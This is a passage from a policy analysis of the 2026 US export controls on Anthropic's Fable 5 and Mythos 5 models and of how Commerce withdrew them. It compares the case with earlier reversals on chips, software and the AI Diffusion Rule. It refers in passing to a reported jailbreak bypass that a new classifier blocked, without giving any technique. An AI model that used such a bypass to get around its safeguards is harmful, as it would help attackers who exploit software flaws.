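| Withdrawal | The agency tells a company that the requirement in its letter no longer applies | Liability for earlier violations, and the power to send another letter |
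| Formal rescission | The agency removes a published rule from the regulations | Liability for earlier violations. Bringing the rule back takes a new rule |
| Annulment by a court | A judge sets the requirement aside as unlawful | Usually the agency's power to try again with better reasons |

A judge who annuls a control has to explain what was wrong with it, and other companies can cite the explanation. Officials sometimes ease or withdraw a control before a final judgment, as they did over Xiaomi and the encryption rules, and they don't have to admit a mistake when they do.

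Even in Anthropic's case, withdrawing the controls did not by itself excuse any earlier violations. Users kept their access for several hours after Lutnick's letter took effect on June 12. If Commerce was right that hosted access is an export, Anthropic made unlicensed exports during that time, and the government has five years to bring a case. Nobody has suggested that it will, and Anthropic could reply that it shut the models down as fast as it reasonably could.

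### June 26: Mythos 5 for listed organizations

On June 26, Lutnick ended the license requirement for Mythos 5 for certain recipients in a letter to Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who had been handling the talks. The exemption covered the entities listed in an annex, their "foreign national employees", and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex lists more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

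The exemption's main legal effect came from its wording on employees, which let American companies' foreign staff use the model. Anthropic had never needed a license to serve those companies' American staff in the United States. It presumably still needed a license to serve their foreign contractors.

This only eased the controls. Organizations outside the annex gained nothing, and Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone. Lutnick wrote that the other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Axios reported that he also reserved the right to change the list of approved entities "at any time".

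Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and his own finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He did not name the safeguards. The most likely safeguard is the list of partners itself, because by choosing who got access, Commerce could keep out any partner it suspected of ties to China, such as the South Korean telecommunications company. The safeguards are very unlikely to have been better cybersecurity classifiers, because Mythos 5's users get the model without those blocks.

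### June 30: both models for everyone

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. His post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that the risk had changed since June 12, but he didn't explain why.

He also wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That is an odd way to describe an export control, because Commerce licenses exports and has no general power to approve models. Just over a week later, a White House official denied that OpenAI needed any permission to release GPT-5.6.

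Reuters saw the letter to Anthropic. As Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to do three things:

- "proactively detect and address security risks" associated with the models
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

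Commerce reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed, or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". The second condition has a doubtful legal basis. Section 744.22 lets BIS act on an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and breaking a promise to help draft protocols is not such a risk. Hiding a foreign intelligence service's activity on the platform would be much better evidence of that risk. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

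The withdrawal also did not change Commerce's legal theory. In both letters, Lutnick wrote that a license was no longer required for deemed exports of the models, which implies that one had been required before.

Fable 5 returned on July 1. In its post the day before, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad, although they no longer needed licenses. Officials seem to have kept some say over who got the model after dropping the license requirement.

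### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published its own list of four commitments, longer and more specific than Lutnick's. It will give designated officials "expanded early access" to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will assign technical staff to help test them. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, give them its threat reports before publication, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June 2 executive order set up. It will provide teams and computing power for joint research. It will also work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

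It is unclear how much of this was new. Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years. It gave no figure for the computing power and no minimum period for early access.

Both lists include sharing information and writing standards. But Reuters' account of the letter doesn't mention early access or computing power, so outsiders can't tell whether Commerce regards them as conditions. If Anthropic gave testers only three days with its next model, it might be breaking a condition of the withdrawal or only a promise in a company post.

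### Stated and inferred grounds

Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risk, the unnamed safeguards, progress in the talks, and Anthropic's commitments. None of the passages reporters have quoted from either letter mentions the new classifier, though most people assume it was the real reason. The timing supports that assumption, as do David Sacks's earlier request for a patch and Anthropic's statement that it trained the classifier while working closely with the government. CAISI's tests probably contributed to BIS's evaluation, but this is also an inference.

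A source at Anthropic told Thomas and colleagues that the new safeguard blocks a technique the company "believes" the government regarded as a jailbreak. The wording may just be cautious, but taken literally, it means that on the day the order ended, Anthropic was still not certain what the government had asked it to fix.

Other explanations have less support. An official told Axios that the government might need a few weeks to harden its own systems, which roughly fits the 18 days the order lasted, but nobody announced that the work was finished. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions accounts that officials yielded to industry criticism and to worries that foreign rivals would gain ground, but labels these as analysis.

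### Chip-design software and the trade talks

Commerce had previously imposed license requirements by private letter and dropped them within weeks. In late May 2025, BIS wrote to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, and required licenses for sales to their Chinese customers. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts. Commerce said only that it was reviewing strategically significant exports to China, and the public learned the details mostly from the companies.

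In early July the three companies announced that BIS had removed the restrictions, effective immediately. The software was the same as in May, and Commerce did not claim that the Chinese customers posed less risk, but the trade dispute had changed. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve more of those exports and the United States would cancel some of its own measures.

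BIS treated ethane, a gas used to make plastics, the same way. Enterprise Products, a Texas pipeline company, told investors in May 2025 that BIS now required a license to ship ethane to China because of an "unacceptable risk" of military use. In late June BIS let tankers carry ethane to China but not unload it, and a week later it withdrew the license requirement.

Lutnick relied on a similar finding of unacceptable risk for Fable 5. If officials could find such a risk in ethane and drop it after a trade deal, the phrase "unacceptable risk" alone is weak evidence of danger. Officials could fairly reply that the ethane control did serve national security because it got rare earths flowing again, and these go into fighter jets and missiles, but that would mean the stated reason for the control was not the main one.

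### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers to comply with earlier export limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. According to Nvidia, officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell.

In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licenses, and Lutnick linked the change to the rare-earths deal. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. BIS kept the license requirement and began approving applications, so it could stop again at any time.

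The payment is hard to reconcile with the original reason for the control, because a chip is just as useful in a supercomputer after the government takes its share. It also raised legal problems, since ECRA forbids charging a fee for a license application and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The administration argued more convincingly for the sales themselves, saying that Chinese developers who can buy an older American chip will keep building on American technology instead of Huawei's. Officials could have made that security argument in April too.

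The next change was more open, because BIS published it as a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, it reviews applications for the more powerful H200 case by case, subject to security requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) note in *Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports of certain advanced computing commodities to China and Macau* that chips passing through the United States for the required laboratory tests would presumably face a 25% tariff first, so the government would still take a cut, but under published terms.

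### The AI Diffusion Rule, disowned and then rescinded

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce stopped enforcing it but did not rescind it. Many accounts, including Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*, say that it did, an understandable mistake since the department's own press release announced a "rescission". Kirkland & Ellis (2025) correctly reported at the time that Kessler had told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and that BIS planned to publish a formal notice later. BIS took 18 months to publish it.

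The delay left companies unsure whether to follow the rule. A month after the announcement, one adviser to exporters said she would "not feel comfortable" telling a client to ignore it entirely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). She noted that Lutnick and senior BIS officials had said they wanted more enforcement and higher penalties.

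A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that Commerce's press release was itself a rule that had to be submitted to Congress. Under that act, a rule can't take effect until the agency submits it. GAO can't enforce its opinion, and Commerce still did not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

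The law firm Pillsbury advised companies that the rule remained legally in effect, including for model weights, and that the five-year limit left some risk for past exports. A company that did what the government publicly said it would tolerate could argue that it had relied on the press release. That would be a strong defense, but a later administration could still make the company prove it in court.

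BIS finally removed the rule on November 19, 2026, but kept parts of the text. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on certain foreign-made chips. BIS did remove the entry for model weights, 4E091, so Commerce no longer has a ready-made public threshold for AI models, and a private letter is now its easiest way to restrict one.

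The government reversed the rule for two different reasons. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries, and both industry and allied governments had protested. The formal rescission came as part of a new restriction on chip exports, which Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and ordered the new rule.

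| | Reason for imposing it | Reason for reversing it | What seems to have moved officials | What stayed in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | A general review of exports to China | None about the software | The rare-earths deal | The power to send new letters |
| H20 chip | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer, as Nvidia reported it | Trade, and keeping Chinese developers on American chips | The rare-earths deal, and later a share of the revenue | The license requirement |
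| AI Diffusion Rule | A long published explanation | Harm to innovation and to relations with allies | Protests from industry and allies, and a new administration | The whole rule until November 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Diversion to foreign military intelligence | The diversion risks "now presented", with Anthropic's commitments | Disputed | The power to reimpose the requirement |

### Did the June control work, or did it lack grounds?

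On one reading, the June order achieved its purpose. Officials asked Anthropic to act, decided that it wouldn't, and restricted the models. Within 18 days they had a classifier that blocks the reported technique, along with promises about future models. In September, Lutnick said the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). The order's short duration is consistent with this reading, since an emergency control should be lifted once the emergency is over.

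The other reading is that officials dropped the order because they could not justify it. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did for Amazon, the classifier fixed a problem that hardly mattered, and Commerce has never published facts that show otherwise. Lutnick also used the phrase "back on the right side" in September, which suggests that a dispute had ended more than that a danger had passed.

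The chip-design software and the H20 did not change between the decision to restrict them and the decision to reverse course, so the danger they posed can't have decided their cases. Fable 5 did change, which makes the first reading plausible for that model. But Commerce also withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 for everyone, though that model apparently had not changed. The list of approved partners might explain the June 26 easing, but not why Commerce stopped requiring a license for organizations that were not on the list.

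Withdrawing a control doesn't by itself show whether the control was justified. A government can drop a well-founded control for a bad reason, as critics said happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. It can also win useful concessions with an order that lacks good grounds, because the company needs its product back on the market.

A test of Fable 5 before and after the repair would help most. Suppose testers hide 1,000 unreported flaws in ordinary programs (the figures here are invented). With the bypass, the June 9 version of Fable 5 finds 300 of them, GPT-5.5 finds 100, and the repaired Fable 5 finds 5 before its classifiers stop it. In that case, the order would have removed a real advantage for attackers. If the June 9 version found only 105, barely more than GPT-5.5, the order would have removed almost no advantage, even though the new classifier blocks the technique just as well.

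Notes of the June 12 calls would show whether Amodei refused to fix the bypass or offered to fix it within days. If he offered, the order sped up the repair very little. The annex to the June 26 letter would show whether Commerce had removed particular American partners that worried it or had only left out foreign ones. An assessment from before the order would show what officials believed at the time.

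Without that evidence, the first reading is right about the pressure, which probably led Anthropic to make a repair sooner than it otherwise would have. Whether the repair made anyone safer is still unknown.

### Letters since June

No similar letter to an AI developer has become public since June 30. Commerce has kept the option of sending more, and Kessler reminded other laboratories of this in July. HSF Kramer (2026) describes the resulting system as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

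The lack of public letters is fairly good evidence that Commerce hasn't taken another widely used model offline, because millions of users would notice. It is much weaker evidence about unreleased models. If BIS told a laboratory that it needed a license before giving foreign customers a model that nobody outside the company had seen, the launch would come later, and the company could attribute the delay to further testing.

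Spencer Fane suggests that customers ask AI suppliers to state in their contracts that no "is informed" letter is pending or threatened, and to promise prompt notice if one arrives. Investors may learn more if the suppliers go public. Thomas and colleagues reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both confidentially filed to do so. A listed company would probably have to disclose a letter that shut down its main product, as Nvidia and Synopsys disclosed theirs in 2025.
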